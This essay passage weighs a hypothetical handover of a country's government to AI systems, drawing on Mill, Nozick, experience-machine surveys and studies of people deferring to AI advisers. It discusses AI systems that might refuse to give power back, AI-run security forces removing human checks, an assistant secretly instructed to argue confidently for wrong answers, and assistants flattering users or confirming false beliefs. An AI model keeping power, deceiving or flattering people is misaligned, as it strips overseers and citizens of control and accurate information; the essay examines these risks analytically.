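Suppose the vote was valid for everyone who voted yes. If supporters and opponents survived at equal rates, only 32% of the people alive in year 40 (80% of the 40% who had a vote) ever agreed to the handover. Another 8% voted against it, and the remaining 60% never had a vote. Unequal survival would change the 32% only slightly. It would be 34% if supporters were one and a half times as likely as opponents to live to year 40, and 29% if the reverse were true.

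The opponents had a vote and lost. Every election has losers, and a government that needed all of them to consent could never act. But Mill warned that "self-government" is a misleading name for majority rule, because the people who exercise power are not always the people subject to it. Losers usually have good reason to accept this because they can try to win next time. Until year 20, the two million opponents could have reversed the decision by winning over slightly more than three million supporters. After that, they had no legal way to reverse it, even if they persuaded everyone in the country.

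Mill's defence of liberty does little to justify the majority's decision. He thinks a group may settle by mutual agreement any matter that concerns only its own members. The two million had not agreed, so the majority made the decision for them. The majority could have imposed less on its opponents by letting them take disputes among themselves to human judges, but it could not have offered a similar exemption from AI defence, since a country can't easily use AI to defend only some of its residents.

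The 60% have a different complaint, which is that they never consented to the handover. That alone can't condemn the example country, because nobody in any country consents to the constitution she is born under. But most constitutions let each generation amend them, whereas the right to reverse the handover expired. People aged 38 to 57 in year 40 were too young to vote on the handover but became adults before that right expired. If they knew about the deadline and had some way to call a vote, their silence is weak evidence that they accepted the arrangement. Anyone younger reached adulthood too late to use the right, so their silence is no evidence of acceptance.

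Mill thought that people confuse liberty with power over others, giving the example of fathers who believed they were free to leave their children uneducated. He wrote that a person "ought not to be free to do as he likes in acting for another". By that reasoning, a generation might choose AI government for itself, but it would owe its children an education that left them able to choose differently.

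Later generations also complicate the case for reversal, because by year 40 millions of people have planned their lives around AI government, and ending it abruptly could hurt them. Mill accepted that people who encourage others to rely on an arrangement take on obligations to them, and to any children the arrangement has brought into existence. He thought these obligations should weigh heavily on the conscience of someone who wants to leave, but should make little difference to her legal right to do so.

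### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Even if the supporters had no right to bind anyone else, they might have been entitled to bind themselves permanently. Mill considers an extreme case, a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, and approves of the law's refusal to enforce it.

Mill argues for leaving people's voluntary choices alone because a person's choice is evidence that he finds the thing desirable, or at least endurable, and because he usually does best when he can pursue his own good in his own way. But someone who sells himself into slavery makes one free choice and gives up all the later ones. His remaining a slave is not evidence that he finds slavery endurable, because he can't leave. The sale also destroys the liberty that was the reason for respecting his choices. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be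 free".

One objection is that this argument would rule out every binding promise, since each gives up some future freedom. Mill largely concedes this. He says that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept limits on their freedom, and that they should generally keep their agreements. But he wants people to be able to release one another from them, and he doubts that any contract should be completely irrevocable unless it concerns money. He cites Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought the law should never enforce an agreement involving personal services beyond a limited time.

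Robert Nozick rejected Mill's conclusion. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he wrote that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. On this view, if my life belongs to me, I may give it away, and anyone who stops me for the sake of my future liberty is treating liberty as a quantity to preserve rather than a right to decide. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted that personal sovereignty could in principle include irrevocable choices, but he thought a state could refuse to enforce slavery contracts because it could seldom be sure enough that the seller had chosen voluntarily, and a mistake would be terrible.

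Unlike slaves, citizens under AI government choose their own work, friends and homes, and each of them gave up only one vote in ten million. Mill's point about destroying liberty therefore applies to their collective control and much less to their private lives. His point about evidence still applies in full. Until year 20, people had a legal way to remove the AI systems, so leaving them in charge was some evidence that they were willing to live with the arrangement. After year 20, they had no legal way out, so the fact that the systems stayed in charge was no longer evidence of that willingness.

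Nozick's view doesn't justify the country's handover either. It would let each person give up control of her own life but not her neighbour's, so it could justify an irrevocable handover for at most the 32% who agreed to it. Humboldt's rule is more useful for designing a handover. It would let voters appoint AI systems for ten years at a time, with the mandate ending unless people renewed it. The example country instead put the time limit on the right to leave.

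### Tying humanity to the mast

Defenders of binding commitments often appeal to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship onto the rocks. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and ordered them to ignore him if he begged for release. The ropes arguably gave him more control over his life, because they held him to what he had decided while thinking clearly. Derek Parfit gives a more troubling example. A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. When he later asks, it isn't obvious whether his younger or his older self has the better claim to speak for him.

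An episode of Forethought's podcast also discusses whether a handover should be reversible or whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast" by making it permanent. The argument for permanence is that people might take power back in a panic, or because a demagogue promised them something. If AI systems really do govern better, people might then undo decisions that were better than their own.

The story of Ulysses supports a more limited commitment than an irrevocable handover. He knew which temptation was coming and that it would distort his judgement, and his sailors could untie him once the ship had passed the island. A society could copy this by handing over certain decisions for a dangerous decade and naming a body that could end the arrangement. People who chose a permanent handover would have to assume that every future wish for self-government would be as misguided as Ulysses' wish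 to join the Sirens. Some of those wishes might come from people who had learned something that the voters of year 0 didn't know. Parfit's nobleman bound only himself, whereas most of the people living under the country's arrangement in year 40 had no part in making it.

The podcast's guest, Matthew Adelstein, argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI, but he doesn't think an early handover should be final. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), he recommends a legal process, comparable to a constitutional convention, that would let humans "retake the reins". He also questions whether AI control is any more irreversible than human control. Humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and he sees no obvious reason why leaving power with humans, who might later pass it to AI, is less risky than giving it to AI systems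 that might later pass it back. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats human rule as the safe default. But humans who keep power can still choose AI government later, so the two options are equally reversible only if the AI systems would in fact give power back.

### What makes a right of reversal usable

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) applies an old distinction between formal and real authority to firms that delegate computing power to AI agents. In its model, the owner keeps formal authority over the firm but cannot reverse an allocation that the AI agent has already carried out. A right to reverse the handover has the same limit. If backed by more than a clause in the constitution, it can give citizens control over next year's budget, but it can't return money that the AI systems have already spent or undo a war they have fought.

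Somebody has to know how to do the work. An official who started at 25 and had ten years' experience at the handover would be 75 in year 40, and younger people would have had little reason to learn. Kulveit and colleagues expect skills to decline even before AI takes over a task, because people stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon replace. A reader of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that reviewing an AI system's proposals won't preserve those skills. People can judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves, and their reviews may go on sounding competent long after they can no longer do the work. The better the AI systems perform, the less likely anyone is to notice. To preserve these skills, the country could have human judges try a share of its cases from start to finish without help, and have a human team draft a full budget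 every year. Both would look wasteful while nobody needed them, and a country under competitive pressure would be tempted to cut them first.

Reversal also requires institutions, since a million trained citizens can't take over a government if nobody has the authority to call a vote or appoint a minister. LawAI, an organisation that works on law and AI, recommends "radical optionality" to today's democratic governments, which means quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they would need to respond to a wide range of AI developments. The same preparation would suit a country planning for reversal. But having the institutions on paper isn't enough. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which elections continue and politicians still pass the laws, but the politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law is.

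Citizens also need reliable information about how well the AI systems are governing. The table for the example country doesn't show who measured the 8.2 or the 95%. If the governing AI systems ran those surveys, citizens considering whether to reverse the handover would be relying on the government's own account of its performance. They would need figures from people or systems the government didn't control, and enough understanding of public finance or criminal justice to interpret them.

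Finally, someone must be able to enforce the reversal against resistance. Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments have always depended on human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and that the threat of revolt has restrained even harsh regimes. AI security forces could remove both checks. In the example country, AI systems run defence, so a vote to end AI government would take effect only if those systems obeyed it or people could still force them to.

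*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might willingly hand decisions back because they couldn't make themselves trustworthy at higher levels of capability, or because they noticed misaligned values spreading among them and wanted to act before being affected themselves. These reasons are plausible, but the AI systems would still decide whether and when to step down. Citizens would have a right of reversal only if the systems also stepped down when they thought the citizens were wrong.

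A country could test this by reversing part of the handover while the stakes were low, for example by returning the budget to human officials for all of year 10. If the officials managed, the legal right to reverse the handover had practical value before it lapsed in year 20, and citizens who had kept up the same skills and institutions might still recover it in year 40. If the officials failed and nobody fixed the problem, citizens had lost the practical ability to reverse the handover at least ten years before they lost the legal right.

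## What experience machine studies show about contentment

In year 40, 95% of citizens are content, so a supporter of the handover could argue that few would want to use the right of reversal and that it hardly matters. That settles the case only if nothing matters to people except how their lives feel to them. Philosophers usually test that idea with Robert Nozick's experience machine. For decades most thought the result was clear, but since 2010 researchers have asked students and online workers about versions of the machine, and their answers depend heavily on the details of the scenario.

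### Nozick's machines

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) describes a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library and comes out for a few minutes or hours between choices. While she is inside, she believes everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out and look after them. In a second version, from 1989, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and she enters one for the rest of her life and forgets having done so.

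Nozick thinks most people would refuse to plug in. They want to do things as well as experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could build. In 1989 he added a case that needs no technology. Few parents would wish their child a very satisfying life in which critics only pretended to admire her work and her partner was unfaithful, even if she never found out.

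If people refuse for these reasons, they care about more than their experiences. This doesn't yet show that their welfare depends on more than their experiences because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, the fact that most people value something doesn't prove that it is valuable. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which would be that people refuse the machine because contact with reality really is part of a good life. That would count against hedonism and any other theory that makes welfare depend only on mental states. But the inference fails if something else explains the refusals better, such as fear of the machine breaking down.

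Nozick also imagines machines that fix the first one's faults. A transformation machine would turn someone into whatever sort of person she wanted to be. He is sure that people wouldn't use it to become brave and kind and then climb into the tank, so he concludes that something matters to them besides their experiences and character. A result machine would produce any real-world result that its user would have produced, including her contribution to any joint activity, and other people would benefit. Nozick still finds such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that people want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

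Of the three machines, the result machine is the closest to withdrawal. AI systems that wrote the budget a country's citizens would have written would be a result machine for government, and would even supply each citizen's share of the joint decision. The example country may have gone further, since its voters presumably wanted better budgets than they could write themselves. The results would then no longer depend on what the citizens would have done, which makes Nozick's complaint stronger. But a machine that replaces only a person's vote takes over much less of her life than one that writes her novels, chooses her friends and brings up her children.

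### Why people refuse

In the most detailed test of Nozick's prediction, the philosopher Dan Weijers gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2014). Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) preferred to stay in reality.

Many of those who refused to plug in gave reasons that had little to do with the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused rejected some part of the story, for instance because they worried that the machine wouldn't work properly. Another 9% disliked the breaks, saying it would be depressing to come out every two years. Some said they couldn't plug in because they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick had tried to rule that reason out.

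Weijers therefore wrote a scenario meant to remove these distractions. A stranger called Boris learns that he has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. He must now live entirely in the machine or entirely in reality, and will not remember choosing. Respondents say which life is best for Boris, ignoring the effects on his family and society. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's original scenario.

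In *Experience Machine Experiments*, slides for a later talk, Weijers (2018) divides this shift of about 40 percentage points into three steps. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change of scenario had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Change to the scenario | Rise in the share choosing the machine | p-value |
|---|---|---|
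| Fewer irrelevant factors, still choosing for oneself | 16 points | 0.004 |
| Choosing for a stranger | 12 points | 0.035 |
| The stranger has already spent half his life in the machine | 12 points | 0.025 |

The last step is the least secure, though it matters most for the claim that people refuse the machine merely because it would be a change. In the paper's notes, the p-value for what appears to be the same comparison is 0.457, so Boris's divided past would have made no detectable difference to the students in the main experiment. The 12-point difference matches an earlier run, from 2011, in which 60% of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger with a divided past and 48% of 93 chose it for a stranger without one (p = 0.051). The slides date their figures "2011/2014", so the figures may combine the two runs.

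Choosing for a stranger is also supposed to weaken people's attachment to their present lives, so attachment could account for as much as 24 of the 40 points. But people may recommend comfort to others more readily than they choose it for themselves, which could also explain that step. Clarifying the story produced the largest single step.

Professional philosophers don't seem to do much better. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence against the suggestion that their training protects them from such mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the scenario, compared with 39% of other people who chose it. One philosopher refused the machine because his girlfriend would be sad. The encyclopedia also reports that the philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one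 version of the scenario to the next.

In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, Stevenson (2018) describes how hedonists have used results like these to argue that people have no widespread intuition against their view. Weijers concludes more modestly that the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that reduce welfare to mental states. That seems right, since 45% of respondents thought Boris would be better off without the machine even though it offered him a vastly more enjoyable life.

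### People who are already in the machine

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer the present state of things because it is the present state. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) connects it to the finding that people give prospective losses about twice the weight of equal gains. In one experiment he cites, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then let them swap. Only about 10% did, although roughly half had probably received the one they liked less.

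If people refuse the experience machine because they are attached to the life they have, they should also refuse to leave a machine they are already in. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by telling students that their lives so far had been a simulation and asking whether they wanted to unplug. Each version went to about 24 students:

- In the negative version, the student's real life is in a maximum security prison. Only 3 of 24 chose reality.
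- In the positive version, the student is really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco. Half chose reality.
- A neutral version gives no description of the real life. In a variant that adds only that it is nothing like the life the student has known, 59% stayed in the machine.

Accounts of this research often report that only 13% of people choose reality when they are already in a machine. That figure comes from the negative version of the scenario, in which returning to reality means going to prison, a detail the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy omits when it gives the figure. The result shows only that most people would rather have a pleasant illusion than a long prison sentence, which hedonists and their opponents could both have predicted.

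The Monaco result is more surprising, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. But only 24 students answered, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. De Brigard also never gave his students Nozick's original scenario, so comparing his 13% with Weijers's 84% means comparing different people who answered different surveys at different universities.

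The philosopher Basil Smith raised several other objections in 2011. The most damaging is that De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew if they unplugged. Staying in the machine to keep one's friends is neither irrational nor the same as being indifferent to reality. Weijers accepts that this could have inflated the apparent bias considerably, although he thinks some bias would remain after correcting for it.

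His 2018 slides report a survey that supports this. Of 140 American online workers, 42% said they should accept a place in an experience machine that would give them enhanced versions of the people they knew. Another 101 read the same story but were also told that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of contact whatever the respondent chose. Of this group, 68% said they should accept, so much of reality's appeal seems to come from the people in it.

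Weijers also found that respondents who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the machine, and that those who scored higher on a flourishing scale were more likely to refuse. He tested many traits without correcting for multiple comparisons, so these links may be due to chance. If they are real, a society in poor shape would be more willing than a flourishing one to accept a comfortable substitute for its present life.

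Smith also objected that students are unrepresentative. In his own survey of people from two countries and many backgrounds, 71% chose to stay in the machine, close to the result for De Brigard's neutral variant. Weijers takes this as some evidence that students are fairly typical. Smith's more basic objection is that people filling in a questionnaire can't feel what it would be like to face the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a detached judge may think more clearly about what has value. This is a reasonable defence of the surveys as evidence about value, but the same detachment makes them a poor guide to how people would behave if they were really offered a new life or a new form of government.

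In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion to status quo bias, his earlier explanation for why people refuse the machine. He also points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those users know they are in a simulation and many of the people they meet there are real.

### Two equally pleasant lives

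In Weijers's scenario, Boris had to choose between reality and pleasure. Someone who picks pleasure may still value reality, just as someone who takes a better-paid job in a duller city may still value a lively one. Cosker-Rowland therefore rewrote the story in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) so that Boris would be just as happy and live just as long either way. Of 81 online respondents, 73 (90%) said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

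Cosker-Rowland did not offer respondents the answer a convinced hedonist would give, that the two lives are equally good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. Cosker-Rowland anticipated this objection and points out that respondents had to explain their choice. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. Indifferent respondents should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

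This reply does not solve a related difficulty, the "freebie problem". If two lives are equally pleasant, even a small chance that reality adds to welfare is a reason to choose the real one. Someone 99% sure that hedonism is true should therefore still choose it, because doing so means giving up no pleasure. Cosker-Rowland's result is thus good evidence that people give reality some weight, but almost no evidence about how much. Cosker-Rowland suggests that many people think both pleasure and reality are good for them but that pleasure counts for more. This would explain why 90% choose reality when it involves no loss of pleasure, and only 45% when it means Boris giving up a great deal of enjoyment.

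In a study by Hindriks and Douven (2018), 29% of respondents would use an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill with a similar effect on how they felt, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A pill is more familiar than an experience machine, which may explain part of the difference. It also leaves people in the real world, perceiving it correctly, though their feelings may not suit what is happening to them. The results suggest that many people will accept artificial contentment if they can keep their actual lives.

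All these answers are hypothetical. The economists Arrieta and Bolte (2023) registered a plan for an experiment with money at stake, *Red or Blue Pill?*. Participants choose between two gifts for another participant, Alex. One is a pair of economics books with handwritten notes to Alex from their authors. The other is the same books with fake notes that nobody could tell from the real ones. Alex prefers the real notes. He is also due a surprise bonus, and participants say how much of it, up to $50, they would take away so that he gets the real notes. They answer once for a case in which he will learn which books he has, and once for a case in which he won't.

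*What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, by Arrieta Zefferino, tests whether people think welfare depends only on beliefs. A participant who thinks so and wants the best for another person, Alex, shouldn't take a cent from his bonus over a fact he will never discover. In the study, 22% of participants treated welfare as depending entirely on beliefs, 42% treated it as independent of beliefs, and 29% cared about both. So 71% gave some weight to facts that the other person would never discover.

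The method assumes that people choose for others as they would for themselves. This may not hold, since Weijers's slides report that students accepted the machine more readily for a stranger. If participants here had the same tendency, the figures would understate how much they care about the truth of their own beliefs. But handwritten notes in a book are a small matter, and people who would spend a few dollars of Alex's money on authenticity might not sacrifice much happiness for it.

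### What carries over to a country run by AI

Everyone in a working experience machine would be content, so a survey of its users would find a higher rate of contentment than the example country's 95%. High contentment is therefore not enough to distinguish a society that is living well from one whose members are all in experience machines. A hedonist can accept this and reply that the people in the machines are living well too. But anyone who would hesitate to call the machines a success needs evidence about the example country besides its citizens' satisfaction.

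The refusals are harder to apply to the handover, because it takes away something different. The machine removes contact with reality. People in the example country lose collective control, but they still have real friends, raise real children and know that AI systems govern them. A voter who would refuse the machine because she hates the thought of being deceived could consistently support AI government. Many people also refuse the machine because they would leave family and friends behind, which the handover does not require.

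The evidence about reality would apply directly if people were content because of a false belief. Suppose the country still held elections, but AI systems ignored the results and made every decision, while citizens were proud of governing themselves. Their pride would resemble that of Nozick's artist, whose admirers are only pretending. Most of Cosker-Rowland's respondents, and most of the participants who chose for Alex, would probably think these citizens were missing something. Nothing in the example suggests such a deception, but it is worth checking who citizens think governs them before relying on their contentment.

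Nozick discusses control in his second version, where he remarks that a person on the machine would probably make no choices, and that people want their own free choosing, among other things, to be real. Weijers's two runs happen to differ on this point. In the 2011 run, people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", while in the main experiment they only felt as if they did. For a stranger with a divided past, 60% of participants chose the machine when the decisions were real and 55% when they were illusory, a difference small enough to be chance. This might mean that people care little whether a stranger really makes his own decisions. But the two runs used different students, and many of them may not have noticed the few words that differed in a long story.

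None of these experiments offered a result machine, which would keep the results real and remove only the person's part in producing them. Experiments on how much people will give up to make their own decisions are more relevant to the question.

The surveys also exclude considerations that a voter ought to include. Weijers and Cosker-Rowland both told respondents to ignore the effects on family, friends and society, to isolate what is good for one person. Someone who answers "I have responsibilities to others" has misunderstood a test of hedonism, but those responsibilities are an excellent reason to vote either way in a referendum on who should run the courts.

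One study, Inglis (2021), asked about a whole society. It described a world in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that supplies constant pure pleasure, with no simulated life, and asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future to aim for. Only 5.3% said yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that asking about everyone may bring in moral judgements as well as judgements about welfare. That is a problem for a study of hedonism, but it makes the study more useful for judging withdrawal, which is partly a moral question. Very few of these participants considered universal pleasure sufficient for a good future, but this is weak evidence about the example country, whose citizens also have work, friends and knowledge.

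Anyone can refuse Nozick's machine and stay in reality, and a person who enters his 1974 tank comes out every two years to choose again. Opponents of the handover could not opt out, and after year 20 nobody had a legal way to reconsider.

### Status quo bias before and after the handover

Supporters of a handover can cite status quo bias as a reason to give less weight to objections from people who have only known human government. If half of De Brigard's students would rather stay in a simulation than move to Monaco, people might also reject a better government because it was unfamiliar. But the bias is a weaker reason to dismiss objections to a real handover than objections to an imaginary machine. Nozick's readers are supposed to assume that the machine works perfectly, so they misread the thought experiment if they worry that it might fail. Voters have no such guarantee, and when a change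 is untried and may be permanent, it is prudent to give some preference to the present arrangement.

In the example country, human government was the status quo in year 0, and 80% of voters chose to end it. Attachment to the familiar therefore can't explain the majority and may have made it smaller.

By year 40 the bias favours AI government, because it is now the familiar arrangement and nobody under 40 has known another. If a survey found that 95% of citizens wanted to keep it, their support would have to be discounted for the same reason as people's reluctance before the handover. A field study that Weijers describes shows how strong this effect can be. Researchers offered two groups of electricity customers the same six combinations of price and reliability. One group was used to expensive, reliable service and the other to cheaper, less reliable service. About 60% of each group preferred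 what they already had, and only 6% of each wanted what the other group had. If the example country and a neighbour with a human parliament both reported overwhelming support for their own systems, those results would be little evidence of which system was better.

Status quo bias affects choices more clearly than it affects satisfaction. Familiarity can't easily explain why average life satisfaction rose after the vote, when AI government was still new. A citizen may also have good reasons to keep the present system, just as De Brigard's students had good reasons to keep their friends. She may have built a career around that system or expect the change to be chaotic.

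To separate such reasons from bias, Weijers uses a reversal test devised by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. It swaps the two options, so the one people rejected as a change becomes the one they already have. Researchers in year 40 could ask citizens to imagine learning that a committee of humans had secretly run the country all along in the AI systems' name, and that they could now switch to real AI government. Citizens who would rather keep the committee are attached to the life they know, whoever runs it, while those who would switch have some other reason for preferring AI.

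The country also has people whose lives resemble Boris's. Anyone who was 40 at the time of the vote is 80 in year 40, and has spent half her life under human government and half under AI, so she can compare the two from experience, which younger citizens can't. Her comparison may be biased, because she may be defending the way she voted or missing her youth. Researchers could partly correct for both by comparing former supporters with former opponents and asking about specific matters such as the courts. If most of the former opponents now preferred AI government, that would be better evidence in its favour than the contentment of people who have never lived under anything else.

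## How much people value making their own decisions

A former opponent who now prefers AI government may be judging it only by its results. She might still give up some of those results to take part in decisions again. The experience machine studies would not reveal this, because the machine takes away contact with reality rather than control. Economists have measured how much people will pay to make small decisions themselves, and other researchers have observed what people do when an AI system offers to decide for them.

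### What people will pay to decide

Someone who refuses to delegate a decision may expect to make a better decision herself. She values control for its own sake only if she keeps it even when she expects delegating to produce a better result.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a two-stage experiment to separate the value people place on deciding from the money at stake. In the first stage, each participant could make a decision about a project or delegate it to another participant, the agent. Whoever decided also chose an effort level, and more effort cost more money but raised the chance of success. The participant named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate, so at that level she should have been indifferent between deciding and delegating. Each option then amounted to a lottery with known odds and payoffs. In the second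 stage, she saw these lotteries with no decision attached and stated how much certain money each was worth to her. If she had cared only about money, she would have valued the two equally. On average, participants valued the delegation lottery about 17% more highly, so they had required that much extra to give up the decision.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) describes an experiment in which each participant previewed quiz questions that she or a partner would later answer, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. Only afterward did she learn that she would choose between two $20 bets, one on her answering a particular question correctly and one on her partner answering a different one correctly. The screen showed her estimates as she chose. If she had given herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%, betting on herself would cost her $1 on average by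 her own estimates. Overconfidence can't explain that choice, because it would already have raised her estimate of herself.

Given their beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of these choices if they had cared only about money, but they did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to do this, or $0.62 to $1.19 according to Owens and colleagues' working paper (2012). The amount varied a lot between participants. The most common amount was zero, but somewhat more than a quarter would pay for control, and a few would pay to avoid it.

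People might also bet on themselves because they know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, and many dislike betting on odds they are unsure of. But when the researchers gave some participants extra information about the partner, including his score on an earlier quiz, they found little sign that the premium shrank. They suspect that their method understates the premium, since few people like to make a bet when they can see from the numbers that it is a losing one. A separate group who saw the questions but no probabilities bet on themselves even more often, although some of that could be overconfidence.

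It is less clear what the participants were paying for. *Don't patronize me!*, an experiment on people's wish to determine their own outcomes, mentions a finding by Neri and Rommeswinkel that people prefer that others not affect their payoff. Someone with that preference wants to be left alone more than she wants to decide, so an AI government that left her private life untouched might satisfy her completely.

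None of these experiments measured how much people value collective control. A participant who bets on herself determines her whole payoff, while a voter in the example country has one vote in ten million. But people seem to value even slight influence, so she may value her vote even though it has almost no effect on the result. *Don't patronize me!* also cites experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people rejected an algorithm that predicted far better than they could, unless they could adjust its predictions a little. A government could use this finding to design a handover that people would accept and that left them some real influence, but someone who just wanted their agreement could equally use it by letting them adjust only what didn't matter.

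### Following an AI system that is wrong

In the quiz experiment, keeping control took no extra work, because participants had to answer the questions whichever bet they chose. With an AI assistant, people who want to keep control usually have to do the thinking themselves.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let most of them consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and confidently argue for the tempting one in others. In the first of three studies, with 359 participants, people who could use the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive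 surrender", which means adopting the system's answer with hardly any scrutiny instead of using the system to help with one's own thinking.

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm because it excludes puzzles on which people didn't consult the assistant. Across all the puzzles on which the assistant was set to give a wrong answer, people asked for that answer and followed it about 42% of the time (52.8% × 79.8%). Many of them would have made the same mistake alone, because the assistant's wrong answer was the one the puzzle was designed to suggest. Participants with no assistant got 45.8% right. Those with access to one got 31.5% right on the puzzles where it was wrong and 71.0% where it was right. Access to the assistant therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points when its advice was bad and raised it by about 25 when its advice was good. Following the assistant would have been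 a sensible policy if it had been right more often than it was in this study.

More worryingly, people couldn't tell which situation they were in. Those with an assistant were 11.7 points more confident in their answers, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong, and their confidence didn't fall reliably as it made more mistakes. In the third study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. The study changed pay and feedback together, so it can't show which helped.

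Another set of experiments found that trust in AI advisers started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five questions with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust an adviser with a record of being right much more than one with a record of being wrong (67% against 21% of the time). Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one 38%. In the one experiment that compared them, people also trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% to 65%).

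An experimenter can reveal the answer to a puzzle, but a citizen who wonders whether the AI systems set the right budget will never see how a different budget would have turned out. If she behaves like Jones's participants, she will keep trusting the systems about as much whether they govern well or badly.

Relying on AI can also make it harder to stop. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating what AI produced and, when they got stuck, turned to more AI instead of repairing their own understanding. This worked for one student, who had been unable to find an error that a newer model then explained. These are the students' own accounts, so they illustrate how dependence might deepen but don't show how often it does.

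### Handing over personal decisions

*Who's in Charge?* covers decisions that matter more to people than laboratory puzzles do, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The paper, some of whose authors work at Anthropic, defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Deferring to someone doesn't count as disempowerment in itself, and losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see clearly or act on what they care about.

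A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. AI models rated each conversation for three kinds of disempowerment potential, on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Their ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly lenient test with only four levels.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings where the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs that it happened |
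|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality: the assistant confirms false or doubtful beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement: the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Action: the user leaves value-laden decisions to the assistant | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

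The ratings come from a different sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to mark with a thumbs up or down, so the table can include ratings for a kind of harm that the December sample didn't contain.

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 of them daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. *Who's in Charge?* does not identify the cause, which could include changes in the assistant or in the people who give ratings.

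People mostly asked for this. They sought verdicts on their partners and instructions on what to do next, and pushed back only occasionally. Their high ratings could mean that flattery and ready answers feel good at the time or, as the researchers acknowledge, that people have a robust desire to defer. For value judgements and actions, the last column of the table gives some support to the first explanation. When users showed that they had acted on the assistant's judgement instead of their own, they often expressed regret, and their ratings were low. People who had come to believe something false mostly kept believing it, and kept giving high ratings. So ratings fell only where people had noticed the problem. The researchers saw one conversation at a time, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision later and never told the assistant.

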